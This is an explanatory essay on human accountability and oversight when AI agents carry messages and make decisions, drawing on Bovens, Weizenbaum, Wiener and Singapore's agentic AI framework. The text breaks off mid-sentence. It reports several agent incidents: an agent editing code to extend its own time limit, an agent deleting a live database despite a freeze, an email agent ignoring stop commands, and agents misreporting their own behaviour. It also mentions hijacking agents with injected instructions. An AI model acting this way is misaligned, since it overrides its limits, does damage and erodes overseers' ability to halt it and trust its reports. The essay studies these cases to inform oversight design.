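# Human authority and accountability when AI systems carry messages and make decisions

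## What is an AI-mediated network, and what does it mean to be accountable in one?

An AI-mediated network is a group of people, organisations and AI systems in which messages or decisions pass through at least one AI system. An office where software drafts the replies to customers is a small one. Another consists of a loan applicant, the firm that computes the applicant's credit score and the bank that uses the score to decide whether to lend. Such networks raise an old question of administration: when something goes wrong, who has to explain it, to whom, and what can happen to them if the explanation is poor? The question has become more pressing since 2025, as companies began to sell the general public AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions.

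### Agents, and an example

A system that acts is usually called an AI agent. There is no generally agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the common features of agents. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. An agent usually relies on a large language model to turn the user's words into a plan, and on tools, which are connections that let the model search the web, change a database, send an email or make a payment. A chatbot's wrong answer misinforms the user, but an agent with a wrong plan may have spent money before the user notices the mistake.

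Users also delegate more to AI agents than they did to earlier tools. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes delegating action from delegating discretion. A seatbelt performs one fixed action for its wearer, whereas a user who gives an agent a goal also lets it choose the procedure.

Agents also pass work to one another. One agent's output may become the next one's input, or one agent may call on several specialist agents. The path of a task from a person to an agent, and perhaps on to further agents, is called a delegation chain.

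Suppose a traveller tells the assistant agent on her phone to move her return flight from Friday to Sunday, provided that it does not cost too much. The assistant agent writes to the travel company, where a service agent handles the message without any employee reading it. The service agent finds a Sunday seat for €460, including the change fee, and instructs a payments agent to charge the traveller's card. The company requires a human supervisor to approve any charge above €500, a kind of checkpoint that IMDA also describes. Because €460 is below that limit, the payment goes through, and the traveller learns of it from the receipt. It is hard to say at what point in this process €460 came to count as "not too much".

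### Messages and decisions

The agents here mediate communication, among other things. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), defined AI-mediated communication as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. The agent may do as little as correct a spelling or as much as write the whole message. The sender's supervision also varies. With Gmail's suggested replies, the sender picks one, edits it or ignores them all; at the other extreme, software carries on the conversation with hardly any input from the person it represents. The definition excludes conversations with assistants such as Siri, which don't represent another person, and the software that ranks posts in a social media feed. The traveller's case does not fully fit the definition, because the assistant agent writes on her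 behalf but no person receives the message. In 2020 the three researchers could still assume a human at each end.

The agents also mediate decisions. An AI system may score (this applicant is a poor risk), recommend (refuse the loan) or execute (refuse it and send the letter). The degree of automation is a poor guide to how much is at stake. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the *SCHUFA* judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Loi and Spielkamp (2021) reach a similar view from ethics in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*. They argue that software that only calculates risk scores for criminal justice may deserve more attention than software that translates foreign company news without human help.

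### Where the people stand

Most writing on the subject describes the human role in these processes in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop when no output can take effect without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop when the system runs by default and the person can stop it or change the result. A human is out of the loop when the system runs and nobody can step in on a particular case.

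Baum and Laux compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. Their test is easy to apply: take the person away and see whether anything still comes out. A compulsory sign-off is a gate by this test, however routine it has become. In the travel company, the supervisor is in the loop for a charge of €600. For the €460 she is on the loop if she watches charges on a screen and can cancel one before it goes through. If all she gets is a monthly report, she is out of the loop as far as that charge is concerned, although Baum and Laux would still count her as on the loop in a looser sense if she can use the report to change the rules for later charges. So one person can stand in several places at once, and "there is a human in the loop" means little until someone adds for which decision. (Engineers grade the same arrangements on finer scales, the levels of automation.)

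The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, issued by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission in 2020, includes examples from companies. The ride-hailing firm Grab left humans out of the loop because it makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for a person to review, and a poor allocation seldom hurts anyone. Suade, whose software helps banks meet reporting rules, kept humans in the loop because reading the results takes expertise and a wrong recommendation can be expensive.

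Not everyone uses the terms this way. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" only for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively. It calls a system "AI in the loop" when a person decides with a machine's advice. Two organisations can therefore both promise a human in the loop and mean very different amounts of human decision-making. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners agree that keeping a human in the loop is the default today, and many expect a move to human on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, wants to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grows.

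### Six words for six different things

An AI system may be able to do things it has no authority to do, though writing on agents often treats capability and authority as the same. IMDA, for instance, uses "authority" and "capabilities" as alternative names for a single dimension, the range of actions open to an agent. Yet it also lists "unauthorised actions" as a risk, which makes sense only if an agent can do things it has no right to do. Passi and Singh describe a case from the company Sakana AI, which introduced an agent for automating scientific research in 2024. In testing, some experiments ran past the testers' time limit. The agent should have shortened the run, but it tried to extend the limit by editing code that it could reach but had no authority to change.

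A case from Loi and Spielkamp helps to distinguish four more terms on the human side. An employee in a public body's human resources department uses software that rates applicants from their CVs. Her training was poor, so she does not know that the software is unsuited to some of the posts she fills. Management encourages her to use it for everything, and her schedule leaves little time for anything else. Suppose a good applicant loses a post because of a bad rating.

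| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Being able to do something | The software, which can rate any applicant for any post |
| Authority | The recognised right to decide, permit or forbid | The employee, who ranks the candidates |
| Responsibility | Having helped to bring about the result by one's own choices | The employee in part, and the managers who chose the training, the incentives and the deadlines |
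| Accountability | Having to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question, judge and impose consequences | The human resources department, towards the applicant |
| Liability | A legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty | The public body, if the ranking was unlawful |
| Blame | The judgement, fair or not, that someone is at fault | The employee, as the person who used the software |

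The liability entry assumes the common rule that an employer is legally liable for what its staff do at work. The accountability entry is uncomfortable because the applicant may be entitled to an explanation from the department, but the managers owe the applicant none, even though their choices made the mistake likely. Loi and Spielkamp add that blaming or punishing the employee for her poor judgement does not achieve accountability here. There may also be harms for which no one seems to meet the conditions for blame, a possibility philosophers call the responsibility gap.

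### Bovens's account of accountability

Accountability needs the most care of the six words, because people also use it as praise. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The concept traces back to 1085, when William I of England required the property holders of his realm to give a count of what they possessed. Now citizens call the authorities to account instead. Several languages, including French, German and Dutch, still have no separate word to distinguish accountability from responsibility.

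Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough for a researcher to check whether a given official or agency is accountable. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum that must meet three conditions: the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

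The actor can be a person or an organisation. Outsiders to a network often cannot tell which of many contributors shaped a result, so it matters that a forum can turn to the organisation as a whole. In the travel example, the natural actor is the travel company, at least for the charge. The forum must be a specific person or institution, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, a professional body or even a journalist. It need not be the party that gave the actor its task. The travel company must answer to a court that hears the traveller's claim, even though the court never hired it.

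The duty to explain can be formal, like an official's duty to an auditor, or informal, like the pressure to hold a press conference. Bovens excludes accounts that the actor is free to give or withhold. The forum must also be able to challenge both the information and the conduct, so a complaints page that returns the same text to every customer would fail this requirement, however detailed the text. The forum then passes judgement by approving or condemning the conduct.

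Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that the actor could face consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require possible consequences, because the possibility, even if nobody ever acts on it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without being able to punish anyone, and because a forum may also reward the actor. Consequences in his sense range from fines to bad publicity, which helped end the career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism.

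Bovens's definition distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. Transparency helps a forum, but publishing every message its agents exchange would not make a company answerable to anyone. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, rules and incentives that steer conduct beforehand, while accountability involves giving reasons for conduct afterwards. The €500 limit and the supervisor's approval are forms of control. A company could have an attentive supervisor and still owe the traveller no explanation, or it could make payments without human involvement and answer fully for each one afterwards. A human checkpoint therefore does not settle who is accountable, although much of the public argument about AI assumes that it does.

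### What an AI system can contribute

Present systems can supply some parts of Bovens's account of accountability. IMDA counts logging among an agent's standard components. The log records actions, decisions and interactions, so an investigator can reconstruct what happened. An agent may well provide a better record of events than people relying on memory.

An agent can also explain its actions and respond to questions about them. However, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. The reasoning an agent displays may not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports may conceal failures. The forum should therefore treat an agent's explanation as evidence to check against the logs. Having a person answer for the system does not solve the problem. The employee in the hiring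 case can give her reasons honestly, but Loi and Spielkamp conclude that no reasonable questioner should find them satisfactory, because she does not understand why the software ranks as it does.

Making an AI agent face consequences is harder. A deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system to use) can switch an agent off, retrain it or withdraw its permissions. In Bovens's terms these measures are control rather than accountability, even if a reprimand to an official also does no more than change what happens next time. And if the travel company shuts down its service agent, the loss falls on the company, which no longer has the service. Software's lack of a mind is not the only obstacle, since Bovens accepts organisations as actors and a company has no mind in the ordinary sense either. But a company can lose money in court, and customers if its reputation suffers, whereas AI agents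 at present have nothing comparable of their own to lose. Loi and Spielkamp allow that this could change if machines one day acquire the features of human agency, but for now they define automation as delegation by someone capable of accountability, meaning a human.

Official guidance from IMDA also holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, likewise warn against confusing operational autonomy with moral or legal agency. They worry more that in a long and opaque chain, an action may still be traceable even though nobody is accountable for it. This could happen with the traveller's €460 payment. The logs would show which agent charged her card and on whose instruction. But the travel company could reply that its agents did what her assistant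 agent asked, and the assistant's maker could reply that it only supplies software. She would then have a complete record of the payment, but nobody would have to answer her questions about it.

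## Why should a person make the decision at all?

The travel company could respond to the traveller's complaint about her €460 charge by having an employee approve every payment. She would then have someone to question. But approvals cost money and slow bookings down, and an employee who clears hundreds of them a day may not check any of them carefully, so the company could reasonably ask what it would gain. Writers on automation have offered at least five answers since 1960, based on accountability, error, legitimacy, judgement and control. All five can be grouped under human oversight, but they rest on different premises, and only some of them call for an employee to approve each payment.

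### The IBM line

The most quoted argument is that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". It comes from a single page that people usually attribute to a 1979 IBM training manual.

The evidence for that attribution is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, which he believes was its first appearance online. The account holder said the page came from internal IBM training in 1979. Someone had reportedly found it among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where a staff member searched the collection several times and found nothing. The page may still be genuine, because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. But the attribution depends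 on the account holder's word, and nobody has shown that the line was ever IBM policy.

Whoever wrote it, the argument needs a second premise that the page leaves out:

1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it.
3. Therefore a computer must not make management decisions.

A commenter on Andy Masley's blog rejects the first premise, arguing that people are held accountable to improve or stop bad behaviour, and that training does the same for an AI system. Bovens would class training as control rather than accountability, so the dispute is mostly about what "accountability" means.

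The second premise is more doubtful, because an organisation can answer for a decision that no person made. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI in software security, describes a case from 2025. During a public trial of a coding platform, an AI agent deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The vendor answered for the deletion, although no person had decided on it. Its chief executive publicly called the deletion unacceptable, and the company then separated live data from development data, made changes easier to undo and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

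A more defensible premise would be that someone must be accountable for every management decision. This rules out deploying a system that nobody will answer for, but it allows the system to decide. However, it can reduce the attention given to each case. Ghanem points out that people choose more carefully when they expect to have to justify the choice. A bank executive who will answer for ten thousand automated refusals has reason to think hard about the system, but she will never think about any one applicant. An employee who had to sign each refusal might consider each applicant. Whether that attention is worth the employee's wages depends on what it does for the applicant.

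### An independent check

It might catch a mistake. The argument from error runs as follows:

1. An AI system makes mistakes that it does not detect.
2. People make different mistakes, so a person who checks the system's decisions will catch some of them.
3. Catching a mistake before it takes effect prevents harm.
4. Therefore a person should check the system's decisions.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a false alarm from 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The case is a good argument for human checking, but those people had other instruments to consult. An officer with only the faulty display would have had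 much less information for judging whether the alarm was real.

So the value of a check depends on its independence, which Ghanem measures with a model from research on software reliability. Let b be the probability that the system gets a particular case wrong, and t the probability that the checker overlooks the mistake if there is one. Both vary from case to case. The share of all cases in which a mistake gets through is

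E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average over all cases. Cov, the covariance, is positive when the cases that are hard for the system also tend to be hard for the checker.

Suppose that half of a bank's loan applications are easy and half are hard. The system makes no mistakes on the easy ones and errs on 20 per cent of the hard ones. The checker catches every mistake in an easy application but misses 20 per cent of the mistakes in hard ones. Each has an average failure rate of 10 per cent, and multiplying the averages suggests that 1 decision in 100 will be wrong and go unnoticed. The actual rate is 2 in 100, because both fail on the hard applications. If the checker missed mistakes only in easy applications, none would go unnoticed, because the system makes no mistakes there. Ghanem calls the observed rate divided by the rate expected from independence the coincident-failure ratio.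 It is 2 in the first case, and a ratio of 1 would mean full independence.

The second premise, that people are independent of AI systems in this sense, holds only for some ways of organising a review. Ghanem expects a person and an AI model to share fewer mistakes than two similar models would, because people learn from different material in a different way. For instance, inputs altered to fool a model have only a modest effect on people, and only when the viewers have very little time to look. But people can easily lose this independence. A person who reads the system's verdict before forming a view may adopt its assumptions, and reviewers often miss errors in practice.

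The argument also doesn't show that the checker has to be human. A program that tests code for memory faults by fixed rules doesn't share a language model's tendencies. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems that were allowed no human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. Fixed-rule checks have limits too, since a tool built to find memory faults will pass a program that pays the wrong person.

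People also make mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues, who want to keep people in control, concede that mood, hunger, tiredness and bias lead people to treat similar cases inconsistently. But they add that language models are inconsistent too, and that AI agents perpetuate biases in the human material used to train them. A deployer can test whether people or AI systems do worse in a given job.

Waiting for a check can also do harm. If an intruder is copying files out of a company's network, waiting for a manager to approve cutting off the affected computer may give the intruder time to finish. The third premise covers the harm that a check prevents but not the harm that happens during the wait.

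### Someone who can hear reasons

Imagine a benefits system that makes fewer mistakes than any official. A claimant whose payments it stops could still object that nobody had listened to her. Her complaint is about legitimacy, meaning whether the institution had the right to decide in this way:

1. An institution that makes a serious decision about someone owes her a hearing from someone who can understand her reasons and change the decision.
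2. An AI system cannot give her that hearing.
3. Therefore a person with the power to change the decision must be available to her.

In 1972, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that once no human is responsible for a machine's output, there is "no basis on which one can challenge" it. *The Limits of Computation*, an article about his work, quotes the passage.

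Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the central question for research on human oversight is whether the person subject to a decision has room to understand, question and reshape it. Such research usually examines instead whether the judge, doctor or caseworker who uses the system still exercises good judgement. Computer science research on "recourse" comes closer to Ji's question. It aims to tell a rejected applicant what change, such as a higher income, would produce a different result, and whether she could bring it about. But it usually takes the institution's criterion as fixed, so the applicant learns how to meet it but gets no chance to argue that it makes no sense in her case.

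The first premise does not hold for every serious decision. Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, noted in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that it is sometimes better to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. Examiners who mark papers without names follow the same principle. Hearings can also favour people who speak well or who resemble the official, and a prejudiced official can do more damage with discretion than with a rule. But Mitchell and colleagues observe that treating everybody alike can put people who need more help at a disadvantage. A hearing matters most when the form has no place for the relevant fact, such as that a claimant missed her appointment because she was in hospital.

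The second premise was easier to defend in 1972 than it is now. A language model can process an explanation about a hospital stay, and a deployer could allow it to restore the payments. But the model would not itself be accountable to the claimant for refusing, and letting agents grant exceptions is risky because outsiders can hijack them with instructions of their own. A human hearing can also be inadequate. Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, says that oversight counts only if the overseer has the authority, competence, time, information and institutional backing to step in. A call-centre employee who can only read out the system's decision does not give her caller a hearing, even if the law entitles the claimant to human review.

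### Weizenbaum on choices about ends

Weizenbaum's best-known argument goes further, because it would keep some tasks from computers even if they performed them well. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements back into questions. It startled him how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. According to a summary of the book from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), deciding is a computation that someone can program, whereas choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of things like emotion that are not mathematical. One way to set out the argument is this:

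1. Some decisions are about which ends to pursue, rather than how to reach an end that someone has already set.
2. Calculation can compare ways of reaching an end, but it cannot settle which ends are worth pursuing.
3. Computers only calculate.
4. Therefore people should make the decisions about ends.

Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, perhaps even correct ones, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, attacked the book, and in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's possible intelligence. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured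 people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects.

Buchanan objected that, taken to extremes, Weizenbaum's view implies that even the worst human decision makers are preferable to the best programs anyone will ever write. A defender of Weizenbaum can reply that a bad judge should be replaced with a better human judge, but that does little to help a defendant whose court has only the bad one.

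Buchanan also disliked Weizenbaum's appeal to an "inner voice" that tells people when an act is wrong. He wrote that nobody knows what another person's conscience tells them, so "we do not necessarily feel safer knowing it has been consulted". This makes it hard to use all five arguments together. A judge who reaches a wise decision but cannot explain it has exercised judgement in Weizenbaum's sense, but has given the defendant no reasoning to challenge.

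Even if calculation cannot settle which ends to pursue, people may have settled that before a case arrives. Ji describes how institutions turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. Someone chose those substitutes, and the choices were moral as well as technical. If a bank's system refuses every applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 5 per cent, the people who set that threshold judged how much risk to accept for the sake of lending to poorer people, and the system applies their judgement.

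In other decisions, people form their goals only in the course of choosing. A student who is choosing a career may come to value different things because of the career she chooses. A system can estimate her chance of admission to a course, but Ji argues that no prediction can settle what it will mean to become the person who lives that life. By this argument, only the student should make the choice, which rules out a human official as well as a machine.

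### Keeping the power to take decisions back

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was less interested in who ought to decide than in whether people could still step in. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. His reasoning comes to this:

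1. Machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing.
2. People who do not understand what a machine is doing may not know when to stop it, even if they have a switch.
3. The purpose that people put into a machine may differ from what they really want.
4. Therefore people should be wary of handing over decisions that they may need to take back.

Wiener had seen checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, could beat the people who wrote them. For the second premise, he compared the owner of an automated bottle factory to a patient with ataxia, who can have sound muscles but be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. If the owner has set the factory to produce as many bottles as possible, unsalable stock may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, even though he could have switched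 the factory off on any day in that time. In a 1964 passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, Wiener returned to the third premise and worried about machines that people must ask the right questions in advance.

People can also lose control slowly, through habit. Ghanem cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that as automation becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, but those moments are more demanding and people are less practised at handling them. Howarth describes how office staff first consult a tool's advice, then use it as a benchmark and finally follow it routinely, although no manager ever gave the tool the authority to decide.

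Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, which they sort into five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it creates and runs new code. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Below that level, developers control which code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the top level could create security breaches that no developer foresaw.

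They reviewed claims about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and reasoned about how 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness, might fare as autonomy increases. They did not measure harm. Some benefits, such as helpfulness, increase with autonomy. The boundary of full autonomy is unclear, because their summary of the levels includes any agent that creates and runs new code, while their definition adds "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that runs its programs in a sealed test environment is therefore fully autonomous by the summary but not by the definition. The definition fits Wiener's worry better, since people can still contain an agent in a sealed environment.

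Supporters of fully autonomous systems reply that these could teach us about human intelligence or make up for human error and irrationality. Some add that artificial general intelligence, which they hope will help with problems such as hunger and climate change, would be fully autonomous by nature. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over any such system. They see no clear benefit in removing it entirely.

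The harm done by delay is a particular problem for anyone who uses Wiener's argument to defend case-by-case approval, because Wiener himself said that human slowness may nullify human control. If an agent does useful work in seconds, a person who has to approve every step must either delay the work or approve steps without understanding them.

### Three functions that remain with people

Ghanem starts from this problem and asks what is left for people to do once independent software checks and limits on agents have done all they can. He considers a software business in which AI systems write the code, defend it and attack it to find weaknesses. He identifies three functions that remain for people.

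People must first decide what the system is for. Every automatic check compares a product with a stated requirement, so it cannot detect a harm that the requirement itself permits. Ghanem argues that the people or organisation a system serves are entitled to say what it should do, not that people are especially good at writing requirements. His argument reaches Weizenbaum's conclusion without any theory about what computers can understand.

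Second, someone must be accountable. Ghanem bases this on current law and governance rules, which hold people and organisations responsible, and he accepts that a country could choose otherwise. He adds that the accountable person needs real authority over the system.

The third function is to halt the system from outside. An attacker who corrupts the model behind several checks may disable all of them at once, so at least one means of stopping the system must not depend on that model. A simple automatic device can shut the system down, but a person has to decide when it should do so and whether to trust the device.

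Ghanem says that none of these functions requires a person to approve individual actions. The list seems about right for software security, but it would be too short for a benefits office, because a claimant, unlike code under test, is entitled to a hearing. Howarth, whose examples come from public administration, education and health, agrees that people need not perform every step, but he says that institutions must preserve, among other things, the ability to contest outcomes.

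### A person in every case, or only behind the rules?

| Argument | Does it require a person in each case? | What it requires of people otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | No | To answer for the system, with enough authority to change or withdraw it |
| Error | Only where a person is the best independent check available and waiting does less harm than the mistakes would | To find out which checks catch which mistakes |
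| Legitimacy | In each case that the affected person contests | To keep someone available who can change the decision |
| Judgement | Only where the end takes shape in the case itself, and then it must be the person whose life is at stake | To choose the goals and revise them |
| Retained control | No | To set limits, stay in practice and be able to halt the system |

On these answers, the travel company can let its agents make €460 charges without an employee approving each one, as long as managers will answer for what the agents do and reconsider the €500 limit if complaints come in. It also needs someone on the staff who can listen to the traveller and refund her. That person can hear her complaint after the payment, because a refund undoes most of the harm.

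If a claimant whose benefits stop cannot pay her rent while she waits for an appeal, a hearing after the decision comes too late. The argument from legitimacy then supports giving her a hearing before the payments end. In an office where most claimants are in that situation, a person would be involved in nearly every case that ends in refusal.

People whose only job is to set the rules still have to look at some of the cases. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory had set a rule and had the authority to change it, but he went bankrupt because he did not find out in time that the bottles weren't selling.

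## What is bounded automation?

An organisation that lets software act alone under rules set by its people depends on those rules holding. The travel company's payments agent may charge up to €500 without asking, so it matters what happens when a fare comes to €510. Writers usually call this arrangement "bounded autonomy" and occasionally "bounded automation", but neither phrase has a settled meaning. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the software company Dayos has an agent that closes 60 per cent of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Dayos reserves "bounded automation" for a possible later step, in which the agent would make some high-risk changes once better safeguards exist. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, use "bounded autonomy" for a design in which a language model only proposes actions, and a company's existing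 software checks them and carries them out.

Most of these uses fit one definition. Automation is bounded if it may act without asking only within limits that meet four conditions: the limits are explicit, people set them, people can withdraw them, and something other than the system's own judgement enforces them.

### The four conditions

The company's €500 limit is explicit because anyone can tell whether a given charge exceeds it. The traveller set no explicit limit when she told her assistant agent that the new flight should not cost too much, because the agent had to decide how much was too much.

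Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, distinguishes executing a decision from revision authority, the authority to change how the system makes that decision. A learned program that chooses which data to drop from a computer's fast memory makes that choice constantly, but it cannot retrain itself or rewrite its own code. Similarly, the payments agent can make every charge up to €500 and still be bounded. If it could raise its own limit to €600 after a run of successful bookings, the €500 would no longer bind it, and the real limit would be whatever ceiling the managers had prevented it from changing. Tan would let an AI system rewrite large parts of a program, provided that people still decide what the program is for and what counts as correct.

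The third condition rules out limits that the system can ignore or alter, like the time limit that Sakana's research agent tried to extend.

Withdrawing permission also has to work without the agent's cooperation. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, access to her email. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite several stop commands she sent from her phone, until she terminated the process by hand. Her commands were more text for the agent to interpret, whereas terminating the process removed its ability to act. Even then, withdrawing permission does not reverse what the agent has already done. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on who authorised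 it. The travel company can cut off its payments agent in a second, but it would still have to refund any wrong charges one by one.

### Levels, stages and operating conditions

In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT defined ten levels of automation, which describe how a person and a computer can share a decision. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a set of options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 up, it acts first. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so if asked, and at level 9 it does so only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it ignores the person.

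In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that one system can operate at several levels at once. They divided its work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and graded each separately. The travel company's service agent could search for seats and compare fares entirely by itself, but wait for a supervisor before booking anything.

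These scales describe how a person and a computer divide a decision, but not which decisions the computer may make. An agent that pays a refund and then reports it is at level 7 whether the refund is $20 or $20,000.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving systems partly by their operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. A car might drive itself on motorways in dry weather, then hand control back to the driver or come to a safe stop when it starts to snow. Only level 5, the highest level, has no such restriction.

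The phrase "bounded autonomy" also has a source in psychology and economics. *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen's chapter on military AI, models it on Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality." Simon argued that most real problems are too complex for the human mind to solve as an ideal reasoner would, so people build a simplified model of their situation and behave sensibly by the standards of that model. Schraagen argues that machines are similarly autonomous only with respect to a simplified model of their surroundings, and that the real world varies far more than they can adapt to.

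A bound in Simon's sense is a limit of ability that nobody chose. A car that cannot cope with snow has such a bound even if the law and its maker let it drive in any weather. Schraagen uses the word in another sense when he discusses weapons, where most of the bounds he describes are human decisions. He calls a weapon's ability to select and attack targets "platform autonomy". He calls deciding what the weapon should do, and within which constraints, "mission autonomy", and he assigns that to people. An operational design domain links the two senses, because engineers find out which conditions a car cannot handle and then forbid it to drive in them. Bounded automation, as defined above, concerns what a system is forbidden to do.

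Bounded automation does not require AI, as one of Schraagen's examples shows. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which date from the 1970s, defend warships against incoming threats. The crew sets minimum and maximum values for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach, then switches the system on. It tracks and fires at anything within those values, while people supervise it and can physically disable it. This seems to satisfy all four conditions, yet the system will also destroy a friendly aircraft that matches the settings. The four conditions keep a machine within its limits, but people still have to choose those limits well.

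### What an agent can do and how freely it chooses

Singapore's framework gives the most detailed official advice on setting limits for AI agents. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after more than 60 companies commented on the first version. It recommends that organisations deploying agents limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly.

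The advice on limits starts by distinguishing an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent.

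| | Small action-space | Large action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything | Browses the web, writes and tests code, and releases it, all independently |

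IMDA's recommended limits follow this division. An organisation restricts the agent's action-space by giving it only the tools and data its task requires, and restricts its autonomy by making it follow a written procedure instead of planning every step itself. IMDA also recommends limiting the damage from a malfunction, which an organisation can do by running risky tasks in an isolated environment and preparing a way to take the agent offline. It warns that some risk will remain and that the organisation has to decide whether it can accept it.

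A list of tools can misrepresent an agent's action-space. Some agents have only one main tool, a computer with a browser, which they operate by clicking, scrolling and typing. Such an agent can do nearly everything a person could do at the same screen, so the organisation has to restrict what the computer can reach.

Safin and Balta grade both dimensions on five-level scales, using "agency" for what IMDA calls "action-space", and argue that designers cannot set the two independently in practice. When an agent works with less supervision, people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so it should have less power to do damage. In one of their examples, an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can run almost unattended because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that files contracts by itself, and writes to the official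 record at every step, works with similarly little supervision but can do far more damage, and they consider that combination the hardest to deploy today. They illustrate the trade-off with a sketch and do not measure it.

The principle is sensible, but the ability to read is more dangerous than the example suggests. An agent that can read customers' records and also send requests to outside websites can leak the records without changing any of them. IMDA therefore treats access to sensitive data as a separate risk from the ability to modify things.

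### Three sets of actions

Researchers at Santander's AI laboratory have put the same ideas into set notation. In the scheme that de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose for banks, D is the set of all actions that an agent is able to perform. A first filter, made up of the organisation's policies, leaves the permissible subset D′. A second filter takes account of the agent's role, its current authority and the risk in the situation, and leaves the actions that the agent may execute without escalation, meaning without referring them to a person. They call this smallest set the effective decision space, or EDS. So

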